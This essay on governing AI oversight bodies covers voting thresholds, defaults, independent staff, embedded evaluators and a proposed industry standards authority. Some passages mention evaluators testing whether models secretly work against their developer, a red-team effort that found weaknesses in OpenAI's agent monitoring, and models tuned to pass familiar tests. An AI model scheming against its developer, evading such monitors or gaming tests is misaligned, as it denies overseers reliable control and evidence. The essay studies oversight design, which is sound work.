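Even a written protection may no longer prevent a president from dismissing members of US agencies. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the grounds for removal listed in the law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so by six votes to three, struck down the FTC's removal protection, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it.

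The majority argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use the president's power, so that voters know whom to blame. The three dissenting justices replied that the decision unsettles more than a century of law and practice. They and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them.

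The justices left open what happens to bodies without executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the powers that require presidential control include making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. On the day of that ruling, the justices also sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow and says the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

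The president could therefore probably dismiss at will the members of a new federal commission that could make binding rules for AI companies. Members of a purely advisory commission might be easier to protect from dismissal, but the privacy board's members have been trying to establish that in court since February 2025. The decision doesn't apply to OpenAI's safety committee or Meta's Oversight Board, because their members aren't government officers.

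Congress can still set quorums and voting thresholds. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to act, and three of its members belong to the president's party. If the president dismisses the other two, the commission can't act. The rule therefore protects the minority members when the president wants the commission to act, but makes dismissing them more attractive when the president wants it to do nothing. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may make it hard for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

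### How many votes to hold a model?

The right voting threshold depends on how well members judge the evidence and how many of them ignore it. Suppose each of the seven members votes to hold back a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. Their judgements are independent, and holding a model takes four votes. The chance that at least four members vote to hold a dangerous model is

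35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 96.7%

Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the same calculation gives 3.3% for a safe model. The table shows what happens when some members always vote for the same side.

| How members vote | Votes needed to hold | Dangerous models held | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven follow the evidence | 4 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| All seven follow the evidence | 3 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
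| Developer and investor never vote to hold | 4 | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| Developer and investor never vote to hold | 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Rival and campaign group always vote to hold | 4 | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| Both pairs ignore the evidence | 4 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Both pairs ignore the evidence | 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |

Two members who never vote to hold make the panel much less accurate, because four of the other five must then agree to hold a model. Lowering the threshold from four votes to three restores most of the lost accuracy. But if the rival and the campaign group also ignore the evidence and always vote to hold, a threshold of three lets one mistaken vote from an honest member stop a safe model, and the panel holds almost half of all safe models. At a threshold of four, the two pairs cancel out, like the two opposed members in the earlier example of five voters, though the panel is still less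 accurate than seven honest members would be.

Letting the developer and the investor speak but not vote is often better than lowering the threshold. If three of the other five members can hold a model, the panel again holds 94.2% of unsafe models and 5.8% of safe ones. If the developer and the investor would have voted honestly, the panel loses two useful votes. But it still holds only 5.8% of safe models, whereas it would hold 14.8% if any three of the seven members could stop a release.

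### Weighing the two mistakes

Requiring three votes to hold a model, rather than four, stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones. Suppose the panel reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and all seven members follow the evidence. Under a four-vote rule, the panel releases about 3.3 dangerous models and holds 30 safe ones. Under a three-vote rule, it releases about 0.5 dangerous models and holds 133 safe ones. The three-vote rule prevents about 2.9 bad releases but adds 103 needless delays, so it is better only if a bad release does more than 36 times as much harm as a needless delay.

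| Cost of a bad release, in needless delays | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.25 to 36 | 4 votes |
| 36 to 576 | 3 votes |
| 576 to 9,216 | 2 votes |

A committee could set different voting thresholds for different kinds of risk. A threshold of as few as two votes could be reasonable if a faulty model might help someone cause mass deaths, while four or more would make sense if the worst likely result is a few weeks of embarrassing errors. Members will disagree about how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so they should settle the thresholds before they know whose model they will review first.

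These figures also assume that members vote the same way under every threshold. If members vote strategically, as described earlier, a low threshold could lose part of its benefit, because a third vote to hold is decisive only when most colleagues have voted to release.

Correlated judgements are a bigger problem. Suppose that in half of all cases all seven members rely on the same test report, which is right 80% of the time, and vote together. In the other half they judge independently. The four-vote rule then holds 88.3% of dangerous models and 11.7% of safe ones. Lowering the threshold to three raises these figures to 89.8% and 17.4%. Both rules hold fewer dangerous models than the 96.7% that the four-vote rule would hold if members always judged independently.

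If the members always relied on the same report, the threshold would make no difference, so paying for a second team of testers would help far more than changing the voting rule.

### Pausing and resuming

A committee may want pausing a release to be easier than resuming it, because some harms are hard to undo. But if a seven-member committee needs three votes to pause and four to resume, the four members who opposed a pause can end it at once. A low threshold for pausing has little effect unless resuming takes more votes than the pause's opponents have, or the pause has a minimum length.

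If resuming takes five votes, three members can both start a pause and keep it going. When everyone follows the evidence and the panel gets new, independent tests before it reconsiders, only 0.9% of dangerous models are on the market after the second vote, and 2.2% of safe ones are still on hold. But 14.8% of safe models have had to wait.

This combination encourages brinkmanship, in which members threaten an outcome that hurts everyone in order to win a concession. The rival, the campaign group and the security office could pause a safe model and refuse to lift the pause until the developer agreed to something unrelated, such as a longer test for its next product.

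A pause that ends automatically would weaken that threat. The panel could let three members stop a release for 30 days but require four votes to extend the pause. This would give a worried minority time for more tests without a permanent veto. The rules could allow a second pause only if new evidence appeared, so that the minority couldn't order one pause after another.

### Deadlines and defaults

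A deadline prevents endless discussion, but somebody can usually influence when the clock starts or stops. The developer might send a huge file of test results shortly before the vote. If members can stop the clock by asking for more information, the campaign group could keep asking to delay the vote. The clock should therefore start when staff confirm that the file is complete, and members should have to submit their questions together, early in the review.

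The default rule decides the outcome when time runs out. It also determines the effect of an absence, because a member who stays away, or an appointer who leaves a seat empty, in effect votes for the default. Suppose that release is the default and holding a model takes four votes. If two honest members miss the meeting, the other five hold only 73.7% of dangerous models, the same share as if the two had voted for release. If holding is the default and release takes four votes, the same absences keep 26.3% of safe models off the market.

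The default should protect the public from the more serious mistake. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, that probably means no release without the committee's approval. For a small update to a harmless product, it could mean release unless the committee objects. The company will try to describe more of its changes as small updates, so somebody else should classify them.

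A default that nobody likes can encourage agreement. For example, if the panel misses its deadline, the developer might have to limit the model to a few hundred testers for three months. The developer would lose most of its sales, and the campaign group would not get the model blocked completely, so both have a reason to compromise. The danger is again brinkmanship. Each side may wait until the last day for the other to give way, and if neither does, the default takes effect.

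### Who breaks a tie?

A committee with an even number of members can tie, and recusals can leave any committee with an even number. Many bodies break ties by giving the chair a second vote. If all six members of a committee judge the evidence as in the example, they split 3–3 in only about 8% of cases.

The chair becomes much more powerful on a divided committee. Suppose the law professor has to withdraw, the developer and the investor always vote for release, and the rival and the campaign group always vote to hold. Only the computer scientist and the security office follow the evidence. They disagree 32% of the time, and the panel ties whenever they do. If the computer scientist is the chair and breaks ties, their judgement decides every case.

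If the developer chairs instead, the panel holds only 64% of dangerous models, because a hold then requires the votes of both honest members. If the campaign group chairs, the panel holds 96% of dangerous models but also 36% of safe ones. Every side would therefore want to control who chairs.

An appointer may not need to dismiss anyone to get a friendly chair. The president can choose the FTC's chair from its members, and Trump named a new one on his first day back in office, about two months before he dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya. A committee can make the post less valuable by electing its own chair or rotating the deciding vote. It can also treat a tie as a failure to decide and apply the default rule, though this gives members who like the default more reason to seek a tie.

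### When a decision should expire

The Antarctic commission's experience suggests that an expiry date can make members more willing to accept a rule. It also forces a committee to review decisions that new technology may have made obsolete. That is a strong reason to use expiry dates for AI, where a testing rule could be out of date within a year.

But opponents can wait for a rule to lapse, as the WTO's agreement on digital products did, or demand large concessions for their votes as the expiry date approaches. One remedy is to require fewer votes for renewing a rule than for adopting a new one. Another is to let the old rule continue for a few months while the members negotiate, although members who prefer the old rule could then drag out the talks.

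Expiry dates also give influence to whoever supplies evidence shortly before a renewal. The privacy board's staff published their report in the month Section 702 was due to expire, while Congress was deciding whether to renew it. An oversight committee could reduce this advantage by scheduling its review well before the vote and ensuring, while it still has a quorum, that more than one side will contribute.

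## Can a shared mandate and independent staff hold a divided committee together?

Rules on seats and votes limit what biased members can do, but they don't bring the members' goals closer together. A committee's founders can also make those differences matter less by giving it a narrower question to answer, and staff who gather the evidence so that no member has to rely on another's tests.

### A question that evidence can answer

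Suppose the seven-seat panel's mandate is to "advise on responsible AI". The campaign group can talk about lost jobs, the rival about market power and the security office about espionage, and all three will be within the mandate. Nobody can show that a member's answer is wrong. The mandate also sets no deadline, so a member who likes the status quo can keep the discussion going.

Now suppose the founders write a narrower mandate. Staff will make 100 attempts to get the model to break into a simulated power grid, and within 30 days the panel must decide whether the model succeeded more than five times. If it did, the developer can't release it. The investor still wants 10 days of testing and the campaign group still wants 180, but the panel isn't voting on that. If staff record eight successes, a member who wants to release the model has to dispute the count.

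A panel that answers only a narrow question can miss the real danger. If it can only count break-ins to the power grid, for example, it would have to approve a model that fails to break in but might help someone make a pathogen. The founders therefore need a way to add tests, preferably on a fixed schedule so that nobody can invent one to stop a particular model.

### The argument moves to the test

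If members can't dispute the answer, they will argue about the test instead. The investor might want to allow 20 successes and the campaign group none. If they set the limit after seeing that a model succeeded eight times, they are voting on that model. They should set it before seeing any results, when the rival doesn't know whether its own model will be the first to fail.

A fixed limit still leaves committee members much to disagree about. If a model passes by succeeding in no more than five of 100 attempts, one with a long-run success rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing. If the developer can make a trivial change and ask for a new test, five tries give it a 63% chance of passing at least once. A safer model, with a long-run success rate of 4%, would fail the test by chance 21% of the time. The rules on retesting may therefore matter as much as the limit, though they look like technical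 details.

A company and its reviewer can broadly agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it has crossed a written threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

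### What shared staff change

In the earlier examples, the panel could learn little from the developer's unsupported claims because everyone knew what the developer wanted. Staff who run the tests themselves give the panel evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

Staff can also write the first draft, so that no member can steer the result by proposing first. Staff have less reason than members to favour a particular result, but to protect their careers they may prefer the one they are least likely to be blamed for.

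When all members rely on one staff report, they also share its mistakes. They should therefore see the raw results and be able to order a second test from a different team.

### Staff who investigate crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Its staff gather the evidence and draft a report. The board's five members then vote in public on the probable cause and on safety recommendations. No more than three members can be from the same party.

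Companies and unions with a stake in the outcome help establish the facts, because they know the equipment. They can send the board their own view of the cause, but they don't take part in the staff's analysis. In 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing argued that the pilots might have pushed the wrong rudder pedal, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. Each had a reason to prefer its own explanation. The board concluded that a jammed valve had probably made the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command, and Boeing had to redesign the system.

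That investigation took four and a half years. The board had also failed to find the cause of a similar crash in 1991, and it blamed the rudder only after the later investigation. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (1999), in *Safety in the Skies*, warned that the board depended heavily on companies with a stake in the result and recommended that it use more independent experts.

The board's question is in some ways easier than a release decision, because investigators explain an accident that has already happened, whereas an AI panel has to predict harm. Companies also have less at stake than it appears, because nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages and its recommendations aren't binding. By the board's own count, others have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

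### The budget office and the choice of baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed laws would cost. Democrats and Republicans in Congress disagree about nearly every large bill, but both mostly argue from its estimates. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the office's director, who hires staff without regard to party. The office makes no policy recommendations, and it has a legal right to data from government agencies.

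The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts can still be badly wrong. In 2010 the office expected 21 million people to buy health insurance through new government marketplaces in 2016, but only about 10 million did. The office was still useful after this error because both parties could see its assumptions and it publishes reviews of its past mistakes.

Even when politicians can't change an independent office's estimate, they can choose the baseline it is measured against. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Senate tax bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with letting earlier tax cuts expire as the law then required. Republican senators chose a baseline that assumed those cuts would continue, and the office found that the same bill would then reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The staff were equally independent in both calculations.

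### When governments edit the scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates evidence from approval in a different way. Scientists write a long report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Representatives of up to 195 governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists are in the room to object if new wording contradicts the report.

This gives oil exporters and low-lying islands a text that neither can easily disown. Critics say it also weakens the text. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 report, complained that governments had removed almost 75% of the summary's section on international cooperation, leaving little that made any of them uncomfortable.

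His experience was not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that recent summaries had grown by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. The text shrank where the subject was politically sensitive or governments couldn't agree. Line-by-line approval therefore seems to do the most damage where members' interests diverge most.

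The panel has also been too cautious for reasons that have little to do with governments. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that sea level had been rising 60% faster than the panel's best estimate. Editing by diplomats can't explain the error, because the estimate came from the scientists' own models.

The sixth round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, and an AI committee could not wait that long. But governments don't rewrite the long report, so anyone can compare it with the summary and see what the governments left out. The seven-seat panel could copy this safeguard by publishing its staff's report next to its own decision.

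### The office that Congress stopped paying for

Congress once had expert staff for technology too, at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. Six Democrats and six Republicans from Congress oversaw it. To avoid taking sides, staff usually set out several options instead of recommending one.

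Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. They closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. They could do this by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it.

Critics had complained that its studies arrived too late for votes and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also thought it biased, partly because of its sceptical work on missile defence. The complaint about speed was partly fair, since a large study could take two years. An evenly divided board and carefully neutral reports didn't protect the staff once a new majority no longer wanted to pay them.

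The budget office has annoyed both parties and survived. One likely reason is that Congress needs its estimates to apply its own budget rules, while members could pass a law without reading a technology study. An AI panel's staff would be safer if the panel couldn't make a valid decision without their report, because members then couldn't close the staff office without closing the panel too.

### Four protections

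These cases suggest four protections for a committee's staff:

- **Money for several years at a time.** A majority angry about one report then can't cut the staff's pay in the next annual budget. It can still refuse to renew the funds.
- **Hiring by the staff director.** If each of the seven members could place an assistant on the testing team, the panel's arguments would start again among the staff.
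- **A legal right to information.** New York's task force had no such right and spent most of its life asking for examples.
- **A right to publish on a fixed date.** Members can attach their objections, but they can't delay a report until after the vote.

Staff with all four protections could become hard to control and might use that freedom to promote their own views. Members can guard against this by choosing the questions and by paying for an outside review of the staff's methods every few years. They shouldn't choose the reviewers case by case, or they could punish an unwelcome finding with a hostile review.

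### The American testing centre

The US government's centre for testing AI models had weak versions of these protections in late 2026. The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is part of the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

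America's AI safety agency has changed leaders repeatedly. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the agency's parent institute has filled in since then.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The companies whose models it tests may know what it found, but the public and other oversight committees do not.

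Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information had described a plan to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the plan was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

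Supporters of the change say being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the reports give no example of anyone altering a finding. But the centre now publishes nothing, so outsiders would have trouble detecting an altered finding.

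### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a different source of independent evidence, from outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

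OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to start in early December.

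| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
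| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the access OpenAI is giving them falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

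Employees may be careful about what they tell evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators can learn much less from staff who are afraid.

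Evaluators have also done useful work outside these arrangements. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses. METR also spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

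METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, because faster development is part of the risk METR was studying, but it also served Anthropic's interests, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

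An oversight committee can get around this problem because its members can read material the public can't. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, and can take disputes about access directly to it. The committee will then have at least one account of OpenAI's safety testing that the company's managers didn't write.

### Who should choose and pay the auditors?

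The companies choose all of these evaluators, some of which charge no fees. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or their employees at frontier developers, but it uses a lot of free access to the developers' models. In the six months to August 2026, it secured commitments of about $71 million, seven times what CAISSI gets in a year.

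Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, regardless of the quality of its work.

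An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company for access. If METR published something that Anthropic thought unfair, Anthropic could invite a different evaluator next year. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly despite that risk, but a newer, less established organisation might hesitate.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, identified this problem before any company had promised embedded evaluators. They pointed to other industries in which companies had compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them. After comparing audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, they argued that it matters whether auditors are selected and paid independently, as do access, clear standards and publication. They noted that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders studying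 AI usually lacked.

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

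A regulator could do something similar for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning evaluators from an approved list. The levy could go into a trust, like the one Meta funds for its Oversight Board, but developers couldn't withhold contributions. They also couldn't drop an evaluator for being critical.

AI evaluation is harder to organise than factory audits, though. Gujarat's inspectors could recheck a smoke reading with a second instrument, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Only a few organisations can do the work, so the result of a random draw among them would be fairly predictable. The regulator also needs to be independent. If CAISSI chose the evaluators while its staff reported to the White House, a developer on good terms with the president might get a favourable evaluator without choosing one itself. A committee with members from several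 sides could make the appointments instead, as long as no single member could veto a candidate.

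## How do the AI oversight bodies now being built measure up?

Companies, governments and the United Nations are all building bodies to oversee AI. Six questions help to compare them. Whose interests have seats? What may the body decide? How many votes does a decision need? What happens if it doesn't decide in time? Who provides its staff and money? Who can close it down?

### A proposal that lost its supervisor

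In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. According to TechCentral, the company restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

The next month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. An American standards body would test the most capable models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would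 oversee the body.

Hassabis wanted the body to write some tests that developers hadn't seen, because a company can tune a model to do well on a familiar test. He also suggested it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the danger became serious enough.

In his essay, Hassabis promised board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but not a majority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, reports an independent majority, along with seats for industry and government.

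Hassabis didn't specify how the board would vote, how long members would serve or what would happen if they missed the 30-day deadline. A deadlocked board would help developers in the first stage of his plan, when testing is voluntary and they can release a model without a decision, but hurt them in the second, when a model must pass before release.

Google had already published a similar plan in June, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" whose board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, in unstated proportions. A government agency would have the final veto. Before a major release, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework.

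Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped to develop a version of these plans that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. But a draft executive order failed to win enough backing inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight.

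They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it apparently hadn't opened by early December. Reports differ on how far preparations had gone. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, while Stan reported only that they had considered several well-known people. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

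The three founders don't want the same kind of oversight either. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared their public positions in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a dangerous release. Google prefers that developers certify their own compliance. OpenAI would build up the government's existing testing centre, but hasn't addressed whether the centre should be able to stop a release. A standards authority with no supervisor may be what the three could set up without settling that disagreement.

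### What FINRA has that the new body would lack

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Google's proposal | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Independent experts, open-source representatives, industry and government | Independent directors and industry, ratio not published | 12 public, 10 industry, 1 chief executive |
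| Mandate | Test frontier models | Set standards and receive audit reports | Write and enforce rules for brokers |
| Voting rule | Not published | Not published | A majority of governors in office can remove the chair |
| Default | Not published | Not published | Existing rules continue, but the SEC can change them |
| Money | Mostly from industry | From industry | Fees from brokers |
| Protection from closure | Not published | Not published | Registration under federal law |

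People from the industry hold ten of the 23 seats on FINRA's board. If all 23 governors vote and a simple majority decides, the industry governors need two more votes to win. Brokers elect seven of the ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, large firms three, and mid-size firms one, so the largest companies can't take every elected seat. The board appoints the other governors from its nominating committee's list.

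Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker, but they are allowed to have had one in the past. They include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. People with this background know how firms hide problems, though they may also share the industry's assumptions. The current chair also comes from the industry. Under FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, the chair has almost no special power beyond presiding over meetings, so this gives the industry less influence than it seems to.

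The SEC oversees this board. It approves or rejects FINRA's proposed rules and inspects FINRA's work. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), a review by Congress's spending watchdog, counted 21 inspections of FINRA programmes in three years, covering subjects such as conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance. The public can't judge how strict the inspections were, because the SEC considered the detailed findings too sensitive to publish.

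Without a supervisor, nobody could overrule the AI authority's board if it favoured the founders. The authority would also depend on each company far more than FINRA does. FINRA oversees more than 3,300 firms, which can't sell securities to the public without following its rules. If three AI companies paid equal shares of a voluntary authority's costs, any one could remove a third of its budget by leaving. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so the three founders may not always act independently.

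FINRA has critics on several sides, even though the SEC supervises it. At a hearing in March 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned whether FINRA should exist (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*). Industry representatives and investors' advocates both said the SEC should supervise it more strictly.

### Meta and the developers of open models

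Meta rejects review before release. It has instead offered to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release by even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead.

One large company outside the scheme can make membership unattractive for the others. Suppose common testing is worth 4 units to each developer because it prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry. A developer loses 2 units by waiting for the tests if all its rivals wait too, but 6 if a rival outside the scheme releases first and takes its customers. Joining therefore brings each developer a net gain of 2 units if everybody joins, but a net loss of 2 if the rival stays out.

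Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point about international standards bodies. He said they had succeeded because ignoring them left companies worse off. According to TechCentral, he called a standard that companies are free to ignore "only a suggestion". He also warned that a process involving only the companies would solve the companies' problems and give governments an excuse to do little.

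Some competitors fear the opposite, that the largest companies will have too much power over the others. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

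This matters especially for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a mistaken release is harder to correct, which is a good reason to test open models before release. But a board full of companies that sell closed models would also profit from strict tests on free alternatives. Hassabis would apply the same rules to both kinds and give open-source representatives seats, though he didn't say how many.

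Competition law could also limit the authority. When rivals agree to delay their products, they risk looking like the cartel that Gomez described, even if they have good safety reasons. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that Congress should exempt safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from competition lawsuits.

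### Should the authority test models itself?

In September, the companies were still considering whether the authority should test models in-house. It could instead set testing standards and certify outside auditors, both among the tasks Stan describes.

Running its own tests would give the board evidence not selected by developers, but it would be expensive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so a team of 100 would cost about $100 million a year before computing costs. The government testing centre's entire annual budget is $10 million, enough to pay about ten such engineers.

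Certifying auditors is cheaper, but the developer may then choose its own auditor, an arrangement that made pollution audits in Gujarat less honest. Under Google's proposal, established audit firms would at first check only whether a company had followed its own framework, so they would not catch a company whose framework promised too little. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report, and the report would stay confidential.

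The authority could combine the two approaches by having outside auditors do most of the work while its own staff assign the auditors and repeat a random sample of their tests. Auditors wouldn't know which results the staff would check, so even a small team could discourage careless or flattering work.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 promised to oversee themselves. On 3 December the White House gave dates for the main commitments, as CNA reported. By 31 December each company should form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will develop its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

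Under the accord, these committees belong to each company's own board, so they include no rivals or campaigners. That is probably why Meta could sign the accord while opposing industry-wide coordination. The committees would review whether a company had complied, which is a much narrower job than deciding whether it may release a model.

"Independent" could mean several things here. The weakest meaning is that a committee member doesn't work for the company. American stock exchanges use a stricter test for listed companies, but the company's own board decides which directors pass it, and owning a lot of shares doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. A director could therefore count as independent and still lose a lot of money if a model came out late. An even stricter test would also exclude people with large shareholdings and people who work for an investor, a major supplier or another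 signatory. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to most of the other companies that signed.

The White House statement that CNA summarised contains no test of independence and doesn't specify who would check the committees. The auditors' independence is also in doubt, because each company hires its own. The companies could easily reduce these doubts by publishing the committee members' names and shareholdings, the test of independence they used, and the auditor's other business with the company.

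The default also favours the companies, because the accord is voluntary and a company can continue as before if its committee never meets. The company would mainly face embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of an administration that has already shown it can shut off a model.

### Bodies created by governments

The European Union separates interests that the American proposals would put on one board. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, created three advisory bodies. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The scientific panel's experts must be independent of AI providers, and their declarations of interests are public.

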